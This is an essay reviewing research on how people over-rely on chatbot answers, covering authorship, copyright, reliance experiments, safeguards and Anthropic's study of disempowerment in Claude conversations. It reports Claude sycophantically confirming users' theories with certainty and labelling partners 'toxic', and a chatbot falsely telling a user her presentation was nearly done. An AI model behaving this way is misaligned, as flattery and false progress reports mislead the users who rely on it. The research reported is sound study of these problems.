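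In the rating-only condition of Röttger's experiment, the model received only a number, such as 80 out of 100 for compulsory vaccination, and supplied every reason itself. A writer who approved the paragraph unchanged might have endorsed reasons that had never occurred to them. In that case, the paragraph would pass the endorsement test but largely fail the origination test.

The student essay with the reversed sentence shows the opposite. The student had supplied the ideas, but presumably wouldn't stand by a reason that contradicted the original one. The case of the visitor who made the recipe comparison is less clear. They had given the AI all the ideas and still said the story "does not feel like my work".

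Endorsement is a better test of responsibility than who chose the words. A minister who delivers a speechwriter's text has to answer for it and, in Brandom's terms, takes on its commitments. Endorsement can also be enough for speaker meaning. People who sign a greeting card can mean the printed verse, provided they have read it and want to convey what it says. But someone who skims and approves a draft, missing a sentence that says the opposite of what they intended, is responsible for that sentence without having meant it.

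Who originated a text matters more when the reader wants to learn what the writer can do or how they think. A teacher who marks an essay needs to know whether the student worked out the argument, and the student's sincere agreement with it doesn't show that. Some institutions require authors both to contribute to a text and to endorse it. Draxler and colleagues note that, under the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must have contributed substantially to the work, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for it.

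### What copyright law settles

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office published the part of its report on artificial intelligence that deals with copyrightability. It concluded that people can hold copyright in what they wrote themselves, where it remains recognisable in the result, and in their creative arrangement or modification of AI-generated material. It found that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. The Office also rejected the idea that someone becomes the author of an output simply by adopting it.

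In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool.

Copyright also applies a narrower test than origination, because it protects the expression of ideas and not the ideas themselves. The museum visitor who supplied every idea for the story might own little or nothing in its wording. Holding copyright in a text is also different from meaning what it says. Someone who signs and sends an apology drafted by a chatbot has still apologised, though they may have no copyright in it, and a speechwriter may own the copyright in a speech they don't believe.

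## When users follow a model's wrong answers

People who approve a model's draft usually have no known correct answer to check it against. When a question has a right answer, researchers can plant a mistake in the model's output and count how many people repeat it. The standard measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that users follow, and the measure of under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. Researchers need both figures, because a person who ignored all of a chatbot's output would never over-rely on it but would also get no help from it. Neither measure applies to questions without a correct answer, such as what a friendship is worth.

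### Telling reliance from coincidence

Suppose a chatbot gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the user writes down "Sydney". The user may have relied on the chatbot, or may have already believed this. To tell which, researchers need to know what the user would have answered without the chatbot.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people agreed with 78 per cent of a model's wrong answers and only 67 per cent of its right ones when it gave no reasons. The wrong answers often matched what people already thought, because Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The result therefore doesn't mean that people prefer errors.

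Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and then answer again. They left out cases in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, since nothing the person did next could show reliance. This removed about 13 per cent of the answers to their multiple-choice questions, which came from the American law school admission test. For the remaining cases, write *F* for the number of times people switched to the model's answer and *K* for the number of times they didn't, with a subscript for whether that answer was right or wrong:

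$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{F_{\text{wrong}}}{F_{\text{wrong}} + K_{\text{wrong}}} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{K_{\text{right}}}{F_{\text{right}} + K_{\text{right}}}$$

With ordinary advice, over-reliance was 56 per cent and under-reliance 34 per cent. Bo and colleagues count swapping one wrong option for another as over-reliance. The person would have been wrong either way, but would have learned more by working on the question.

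Bo and colleagues accept that asking people for a first answer may also make them more careful than someone who goes straight to a chatbot. Researchers can avoid this by comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't. That comparison shows how much the chatbot changes accuracy on average, but not which individuals relied on it.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared people's answers with and without a chatbot in three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. It uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. This differs from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

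The seven questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to ChatGPT could consult it on each question or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on randomly chosen trials and the obvious wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation.

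In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People with it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. Shaw and Nave summarise this as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15.

Reports of this work differ on how often people accepted wrong answers because the paper gives more than one figure. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed 79.8 per cent of its wrong answers. Across all three experiments, the figure was 73.2 per cent. In another 19.7 per cent of cases, people rejected the wrong answer and answered correctly, and in the remaining 7.1 per cent they rejected it but still answered incorrectly.

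These percentages overstate the harm, because many people would have given the planted answer anyway. Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. People opened the chat on only about 53 per cent of the trials on which it would return a wrong answer, and an answer they never saw presumably didn't mislead them. If the whole loss of about 14 points came from the trials on which they opened the chat, the loss on those trials was about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases in which people followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been right without it.

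The word "surrender" also describes a state of mind that Shaw and Nave didn't observe. They inferred it whenever someone opened the chat and submitted its wrong answer, so they counted a person who considered the explanation and found it convincing the same as one who just copied the number. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who did better on a short intelligence test followed them less often. Both patterns could arise because people didn't check the answers, or because they checked them and missed the error.

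Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71 per cent right when its answers were correct and 12 per cent when they were wrong. Correct chatbot answers therefore more than made up for the lack of time, while wrong ones reduced accuracy much further. These people had chosen to use the chatbot often, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. There was no reliable sign that the time limit made people less selective about which answers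 they followed.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested rewards and feedback. About half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers they looked at, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92 per cent compared with 88. So they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

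According to Scientific American, Shaw says both practices reduced deference to faulty AI. But the same people got both, so the experiment can't show what either would do alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some evidence about feedback. People who learned after each round whether the advice had been right adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. They were no more likely to follow true advice than false advice, so they had probably learned how often the model was right rather than how to recognise a wrong answer. The paper also notes that such clear feedback may be rare in everyday use. Someone who follows bad advice about a contract, for example, may not learn for years that it was bad.

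### How people can over-rely and still do better on average

Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is right. Using the rounded figures from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$25p - 15(1-p) = 40p - 15$$

The gains and losses cancel out at *p* = 0.375. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time would raise accuracy by 23 points. In the experiment the AI was right about half the time, for which the formula gives a gain of 5 points, which matches the observed difference. People without the chatbot averaged 46 per cent, while people with it averaged about 51 per cent, even though they followed four out of five of the wrong answers they looked at.

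Over 1,000 questions, an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The right answers would add about 238 to the number of questions users get right, and the wrong ones would remove about 8. Over-reliance could still be 80 per cent, because it is a share of the AI's wrong answers and doesn't fall when wrong answers become rare.

The calculation assumes that how much people check doesn't change with *p*. People might stop checking a model that is hardly ever wrong, and each wrong answer would then lower their accuracy more. But in this experiment the drop could not exceed 46 points, because people got 46 per cent of questions right alone. Even with a drop that large, an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time would raise overall accuracy by about 21 points. If a model is often wrong, people who notice might check more, and its wrong answers would then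 lower their accuracy less.

The result depends more on how well people do without help. In the third experiment, people with rewards and feedback got 64 per cent right without the chatbot, compared with 42 per cent for the others. For the people with rewards and feedback, a right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by only 17 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 19. They would break even at about *p* = 0.53, and the others at about 0.31. These estimates are rough, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but they fit the common-sense view that people who are already good at a task have less to gain from advice and more to lose.

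An average also gives every mistake the same weight. A chatbot that improved a doctor's routine diagnoses could still do harm overall if its rare errors involved the most dangerous illnesses.

### When deferring is reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice. People do this whenever they follow a good doctor's advice without checking the diagnosis. Users could well endorse deferring this way on reflection, in which case following a single wrong answer wouldn't show that they had lost any agency. But deferring is reasonable only if users have some idea of how reliable the system is. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot's answer had been wrong as when it had been right.

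In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The study was designed so that the model they could consult was almost always wrong. More advanced models were often right, so the experiments concern unreliable advice and not the best current chatbots.

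In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could ask the model. When the model's advice appeared automatically, the rates were 35 per cent without AI and 1 per cent with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the model raised it from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

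Financial incentives helped only a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked the AI for advice on 4.9 of the six questions on average, instead of 5.4, and their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 per cent. People with the same incentives but no AI got 33 per cent right. In a later experiment, reminding people with AI about the money before every question raised their share of declined answers from 2 to 8 per cent.

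A study that counts only switches from one answer to another would miss this kind of harm. Someone who says "I don't know" may look the answer up, but someone confident of a wrong answer has no reason to. Still, the participants' confidence may not have been unreasonable, since people used to getting good answers from chatbots could expect this one to be right as well. Their mistake was not recognising a subject on which the model was unreliable.

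### Signs of over-reliance while people work

Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance that software could detect while a person is still working. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's answers contained planted errors, such as false admission prices. A user who repeats a false price has probably relied on the chatbot, because they are unlikely to have invented the same one.

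Liu and colleagues grouped similar stretches of activity and found five patterns that went with how many errors ended up in people's work:

- Copying: when planning the trip, people who relied too much typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied less did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- Reading the task first: some people began by reading the instructions or the article closely before turning to the chatbot. This pattern never appeared among those with high over-reliance.
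- Going back to the answer: in the ranking task, some people returned to the chatbot's answer for every item, while those who relied less read it once and then ranked the items themselves.
- Editing: when summarising, people with low over-reliance moved to particular places in the text and changed them. Others scrolled through it and pasted in long passages.
- Hesitating: a few people paused for a long time before they wrote to the chatbot, but accepted its answer in the end.

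The people who hesitated raised their doubts with the same chatbot, which Liu and colleagues had instructed to stick to its errors and justify them when challenged. A sycophantic model might have backed down, but it might also have abandoned correct answers.

These are correlations, and most of the patterns appeared in only one task. Participants were also told to use the chatbot and knew they might earn less if they didn't take the experiment seriously, so they may have relied on it more than they would at home. Liu and colleagues suggest that software could offer help only when someone shows these signs, but they haven't tested this.

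Users may also judge a tool by the mistakes they have seen it make. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for success.

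The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the success rates people had seen carried over, the chance to win was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so they seem to have lowered their bids too little in response to the errors. This comparison is rough, because success also depended on the instructions they wrote for the tool.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they make a tool harder to predict. The average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore not treat a failure on an easy task as a stronger warning. But the bids measure willingness to use a tool, and people can use a tool and still check its output.

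Confident wording has a much larger effect. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, reprint results from an earlier study, Rel-A.I., in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose either to use the full answer or to look the matter up themselves. They chose the AI's answer 83 to 90 per cent of the time when the wording was strongly confident, 50 to 60 per cent when it was moderately confident and 6 to 15 per cent when it was unsure. This would protect users if confident wording reliably went with correct answers. Wang and Hu also had language models play the part of users. Even the best model's rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average, so developers still need real people to test how an interface affects reliance.

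### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, which could help people notice mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people, using difficult factual questions, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The table shows the percentage of people's final answers that agreed with Theta's.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
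|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| An explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links to sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Explanations made users more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. But users who saw sources still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

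Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could have alerted readers to the error. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, and the contradictions had arisen by accident, so the questions may account for part of the difference.

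*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, found a less reassuring effect of sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent with a model's help. When they were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if they thought none of its citations supported it, and 77 per cent if they thought at least one did. But when they were initially right and the model was wrong, a supporting citation reduced the share who resisted its answer from 92 to 35 per cent.

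The two results are compatible. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. Forty-five participants mentioned rejecting an answer because the sources contradicted it. The physicians' figures compare citations they judged to support the answer with citations they judged not to, and a citation that seems to support a wrong answer makes it more convincing. Those judgements weren't randomly assigned, so a physician who already found an answer plausible may have been readier to see support for it. Sources therefore help most when people open them and check whether they contradict the answer.

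### Warnings and extra effort

A safeguard can make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it can only make them more reluctant to accept any answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on scepticism and checking, lists a quiz experiment that measured these effects separately, as sensitivity and response bias. If a safeguard only makes people more reluctant, over-reliance falls but under-reliance rises.

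Bo and colleagues compared three safeguards. The first was a line reminding people to verify the answer and adapt it to their own problem. The second highlighted in red the words the model had given a low probability. The third gave an argument for an answer but left the reader to work out which answer it supported. These are the results for the law school questions, in per cent.

| Form of the advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
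|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 56 | 34 |
| Reminder to verify | 44 | 29 |
| Highlighted words | 38 | 48 |
| Unstated answer | 37 | 42 |

Highlighting and the unstated answer clearly reduced over-reliance. They also seem to have led people to reject more good advice, though those increases could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and the evidence for that is weak. The result came from one of several comparisons and only two questions, and the improvement didn't appear when people estimated how many beans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people would learn to ignore a reminder that appeared with every answer.

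The drawback of requiring extra effort is clearest in the bean task. If any move towards the suggested number counts as reliance, leaving the last step of the calculation out of the advice cut over-reliance from 85 to 57 per cent but raised under-reliance from 9 to 33 per cent. People may have decided that finishing the sum wasn't worth the trouble. Highlighting had a similar effect on people who might otherwise have adopted the number completely. The colours may also have misled them, since a model can give a word a low probability simply because there are many ways to phrase the same point.

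People in the law school task gained more confidence when they chose wrongly whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to when they should check the advice.

In several trials from 2026, it was also easier to change how much people relied on AI than how well they judged it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75 per cent of trials. People rejected its advice on 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. They followed 68 per cent of the correct advice with one interface and 77 per cent with another. They rejected 44 per cent of the wrong advice with the first interface and 35 per cent with the second, a difference too small to tell apart from chance. People therefore made the right choice about the advice on 67 per cent of trials with the second interface, compared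 with 62 per cent with the first, even though they may have been no better at spotting errors. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have made their decisions worse.

Warnings may also lead people to reject correct answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 500 people read about the risks of using language models for health information. Afterwards, they trusted the models less but felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on them. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust. The study measured only people's reported trust and confidence, so it doesn't show how many would reject a correct answer.

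More caution doesn't always lead people to reject good output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested features meant to make people think about an AI's writing plan before accepting it. Under-reliance was highest in the group without these features, though none of the differences in under-reliance was statistically significant.

Making people stop to think also doesn't guarantee they will find the flaw. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected an AI's suggestions for their research proposals. Some of the suggestions contained planted flaws. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote brief, general approval or repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion. Some students rejected a flawed suggestion without noticing its main flaw, which was that the theory behind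 it was invented or misrepresented.

Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, which would at least make any disagreement visible. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment also answered first, but only so that the researchers could measure reliance. The experiment didn't test whether answering first reduces reliance.

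## Who decides what an answer means for the user's life or work

The experiments on reliance used questions with known answers, but people also ask chatbots about things that nobody can look up. A friend presumably meant something by "Fine, do what you want", but the user can't find out what by rereading the message. Lawyers who have read all the relevant sources may still disagree about what a statute covers, as in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's question of whether a rule that bans vehicles from a park also bans bicycles. Whether a friendship is worth an apology depends partly on what the user cares about. Researchers can't count wrong answers for such questions, but they can study how people come to accept one reading and whether they had what they needed to reject it.

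### Treating one reading as settled

Razeghi regards a model's output as a candidate reading that a person still has to judge. He uses "interpretive misplacement" to mean treating such a reading as the settled meaning when nobody has stated the assumptions behind it, kept other defensible readings in view or shown which passages support it. This can happen even when every sentence is plausible. For example, if a park bans vehicles and a chatbot outputs "The ban covers bicycles", a warden can't tell whether that answer rests on the dictionary sense of "vehicle", the purpose of the rule or a court decision from another country.

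Razeghi describes the exchange as a loop. A person asks a question from their own situation, with assumptions they may not notice. The model turns the question, its instructions and any retrieved documents into a text. The person interprets the text, accepts or revises it, and often asks something else. By then, the answer may have changed how they frame the question. Misunderstandings can build up if the model takes the question out of context and the person then misreads the answer. Like Fenoglio, Razeghi holds that only people are accountable for the result.

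He proposes that software should show the frame behind its answers, which he calls an "artificial horizon". For a legal assistant, this would list the jurisdiction, the period of case law, the approach to interpretation and the books it treats as authoritative. Users could ask for a different frame, and a log would record who changed it and when.

The software would also show rival readings side by side. These would have to differ in their conclusions, evidence or assumptions, not just their wording. In the park example, one reading, based on the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", might ban all bicycles, while another, based on the purpose of the rule, might allow a child's bicycle. The software would label each claim to show whether a source supports it, and cite the exact passage for supported claims. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the log would also name the person who chose a reading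 and record why. Razeghi wants this partly to prevent "authority laundering", in which an organisation presents an output as neutral expertise although it depends on value choices that nobody has debated.

Razeghi describes his contribution as conceptual and offers no new benchmarks, so it is unknown whether such tools would improve people's judgment. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since most of their participants never clicked on a link to a source. People may ignore a declared frame too. Two readings shown side by side may also look equally good when one is much weaker. The proposals suit statutes better than a friend's text messages, because a statute has identifiable sources, while much of the evidence about a friend is in the user's memory.

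### What Claude conversations contain

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people were handing judgements of this kind to a chatbot. They illustrate three categories of distortion with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The person's beliefs are distorted if a chatbot leads them to think the forest is degraded scrubland. Their value judgements are distorted if, without noticing, they come under pressure to put economic needs above a forest they care about. Their actions are distorted if they know the facts and their own values but submit a chatbot-written public comment that doesn't express their position.

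A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A smaller Claude model first removed conversations where disempowerment was unlikely, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly handing over significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. For beliefs, severe cases include Claude confirming a delusion or making up information.

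The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. Anthropic published these approximate rates in a summary. It makes Claude and employed two of the paper's four authors when they wrote it.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

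Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate and severe cases were much more common in personal conversations. Together they made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, but less than 1 per cent of those on software development. In the chart in Anthropic's summary, the figure for relationships is about 9.5 per cent.

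Where beliefs were at risk, Claude most often agreed sycophantically and rarely invented things outright. Users offered a theory, Claude confirmed it with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain", and the theory grew. Where value judgements were at risk, users asked questions like "am I wrong?" and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Where actions were at risk, Claude most often supplied a complete script. In one group of conversations, the scripts for romantic messages included emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying.

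Some users treated Claude as an authority over them. They called it "Master", "Daddy" or "guru", asked permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Users most often gave it the milder role of expert or mentor. Potential disempowerment was more common in conversations where users treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, depended on it or were in distress.

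Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement, and that Claude did what they asked instead of redirecting them. The transcripts partly support this, since users usually asked for the verdict or script and rarely objected to it. But a user who asks "am I wrong?" hasn't agreed to accept the answer, and Anthropic decides how Claude responds to such questions.

### How users rated these conversations

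Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with each of the three kinds of risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the harm had happened, ratings fell below average if users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above average if they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Part of this difference follows from the method, because one sign that users had acted against their values was that they expressed regret. People who believe something false usually don't know it, so they have no reason to complain.

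*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer several perspectives, cites these ratings as evidence that chatbots influence users without their knowledge, but the ratings don't establish that. A user may give a thumbs-up to a blunt verdict because it was correct, or because they wanted a direct answer.

The ratings could still affect how chatbots behave, since developers train them partly on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. So the model didn't favor disempowering answers, as the users who gave ratings seemed to, but it didn't make them less common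 either.

### What the transcripts leave open

The study's main figures describe what might happen to users, and Sharma and colleagues had to rely on what users typed for evidence of actual effects. They found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement. They found no such signs for value judgements in the December sample, but a person whose values had gradually shifted might not know it and would probably not mention it to the chatbot.

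The classifier was also a model, from the same company as the model it assessed. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, where "mild" is within one step of everything except "severe". Severe cases are so rare that if the classifier wrongly rated just 1 in 2,600 conversations as severe for beliefs, its mistakes would account for half of the reported cases. The first filter erred in the other direction, missing a little over 10 per cent of the relevant conversations in a test. The classifier also flagged as submissive some conversations in which the user had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

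The definitions also rest on a view of what makes an answer good. For value judgements, a conversation gets the rating "none" if Claude helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. A chatbot that regularly gives direct moral verdicts therefore scores worse, even when the verdicts are right and the user would agree with them on reflection.

The data come from one company's chatbot in one week, when about 60 per cent of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Other products attract different users and respond differently. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

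### Daily users who felt more capable

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) gives a much more favourable picture. The study followed 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors.

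Most participants felt that AI had made them better able to shape their lives. They described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer described gains in dealing with institutions, although one father said he could now judge whether autism specialists for his son were worth paying for. But participants generally did not feel they had more power over the labour market, government or AI itself.

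Errors did little to change their minds. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she felt that AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that participants judged AI more by what using it did for them than by whether it was reliable.

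The gains depended on people's circumstances. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from friends and family. She called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister", and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. Nathan, a teacher with a strong network of friends, used AI mainly for administrative work and reported much smaller gains. Confidence also mattered. Lila, who had long doubted herself, kept revising work emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for the wasted time. Isaac, who already felt in charge of his life, reported no gain in agency.

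These are people's own accounts of what AI did for them, and nobody knows how their lives would have gone without it. Only daily users were eligible, which probably excluded most people who had tried chatbots and found them useless or harmful. Beacock and colleagues say some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skills people will need later.

### Whether the two studies conflict

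The two studies are mostly compatible because they measure different things. Beacock and colleagues asked people how capable they felt across their lives, while Sharma and colleagues looked for risks in single conversations. The great majority of those conversations showed little sign of risk, so most regular users may well feel better off. The studies also use different definitions. Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to act meaningfully on the world, but Sharma and colleagues note that someone can act effectively while following values that aren't their own.

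The same event could therefore count as a gain in one study and a risk in the other. Suppose Angela had asked whether her partner was toxic, and the chatbot had called him manipulative and told her to leave. Sharma and colleagues' classifier would probably have flagged the conversation, but Angela might have told an interviewer that this was when she took control of her life. She could be right, or she could have left because of a one-sided account that the chatbot merely repeated. Neither a transcript nor an interview would be enough to tell which.

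The disagreement is sharper over what a user's satisfaction shows. Feeling in control doesn't prove that a user has agency, since the writers who felt in control of their essays had been steered by an assistant, and users with false beliefs gave high ratings. But it would also be wrong to dismiss what people report about their own lives, which they know much more about than a classifier does.

People with unstable lives reported the largest gains in the interviews, and conversations with vulnerable users had more disempowerment potential in the Claude data. So the people who feel they benefit most may also be at the greatest risk, though nobody has measured both in the same people. A better study would follow users for months, ask whether they still endorsed their decisions, and check their accounts with people who know them. Beacock and colleagues took a step toward this by also interviewing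 four participants in each country together with a friend or relative.

### Giving reasons to someone who can answer

Philosophers also judge whether a decision was someone's own by asking whether the person can explain it. *Conceptualizing Agency* (Zhang and Varshney, 2025) starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intention, which holds that people act intentionally when the question "Why are you doing that?" applies to what they do and they can answer it without observing themselves. For example, a man sketching a robot knows, without watching his hand, that he is moving his pencil to draw the robot's arm. Anscombe called this "practical knowledge".

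If the man has an AI tool draw the arm and someone asks why he shaded it that way, he may have to say that the AI rendered it that way. He has a finished picture but has lost some practical knowledge of what he did. Explaining the tool's calculations wouldn't restore that knowledge, because the question was about the purpose of the shading.

People often can't fully explain their part in a joint effort. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but can say "We're making for the harbour" and leave the captain to explain the rest. Zhang and Varshney call this "epistemic deferment", Ben Laurence's term for passing a question to someone in the group who can answer it. They argue that a chatbot can't take the captain's place, because giving reasons requires an "other" who is conscious and shares the purpose. A user who defers to a chatbot therefore loses practical knowledge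 and gets nothing in return that would preserve their agency.

This depends on the claims that AI systems aren't conscious, which Zhang and Varshney largely assume, and that only a conscious being can take part in giving reasons. They leave open whether someone could act intentionally in complete isolation. Even if both claims are true, a person who uses a chatbot still has other people to answer to. Someone who sends a friend an apology that a chatbot suggested can explain it to the friend, and can adopt the chatbot's reason as their own, as people do with reasons they find in books.

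The argument is more convincing about users who can give no reason except that the chatbot suggested it. The Claude users who wrote "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent seem to have been in this position. They chose to send the text, but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) observes that having the final choice over an AI-generated text doesn't by itself give a user control over the action it carries out. Before sending a message, a user could check this by asking whether they could explain each sentence to the recipient. Zhang and Varshney similarly suggest that people learn every step of a task before automating it, so that they know what they are handing over, though they say their proposals still need empirical testing.

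### A verdict or several readings

Suppose a user pastes in a friend's message, "Fine, do what you want", and a chatbot answers, "Your friend is being passive-aggressive. You did nothing wrong, so don't apologise." The answer contains a claim about the friend's state of mind, a judgement about who was at fault and an instruction. The friend is the best authority on their own state of mind. The judgement and the instruction depend on what happened between them, which the chatbot doesn't know, and on what the user thinks friends owe each other. A user who accepts the whole answer lets the chatbot decide all three from a five-word message.

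Another chatbot might answer, "Your friend may be hurt, or may have been in a hurry and meant it literally. Do they usually write this briefly? Had you already promised them Saturday?" The questions draw on what the user knows. If the user remembers a promise, they have a reason to apologise that they could give the friend, even if the friend isn't angry. The user is also free to ask the friend directly.

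The second answer has drawbacks. Its list may leave out the truth, which in this case was that the friend was getting on a bus. A user who wants help deciding may find the answer evasive. Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues found that participants who had answered such questions accepted more of the faulty answers that followed. A user might trust the two readings more than they deserve because the chatbot had asked a question first.

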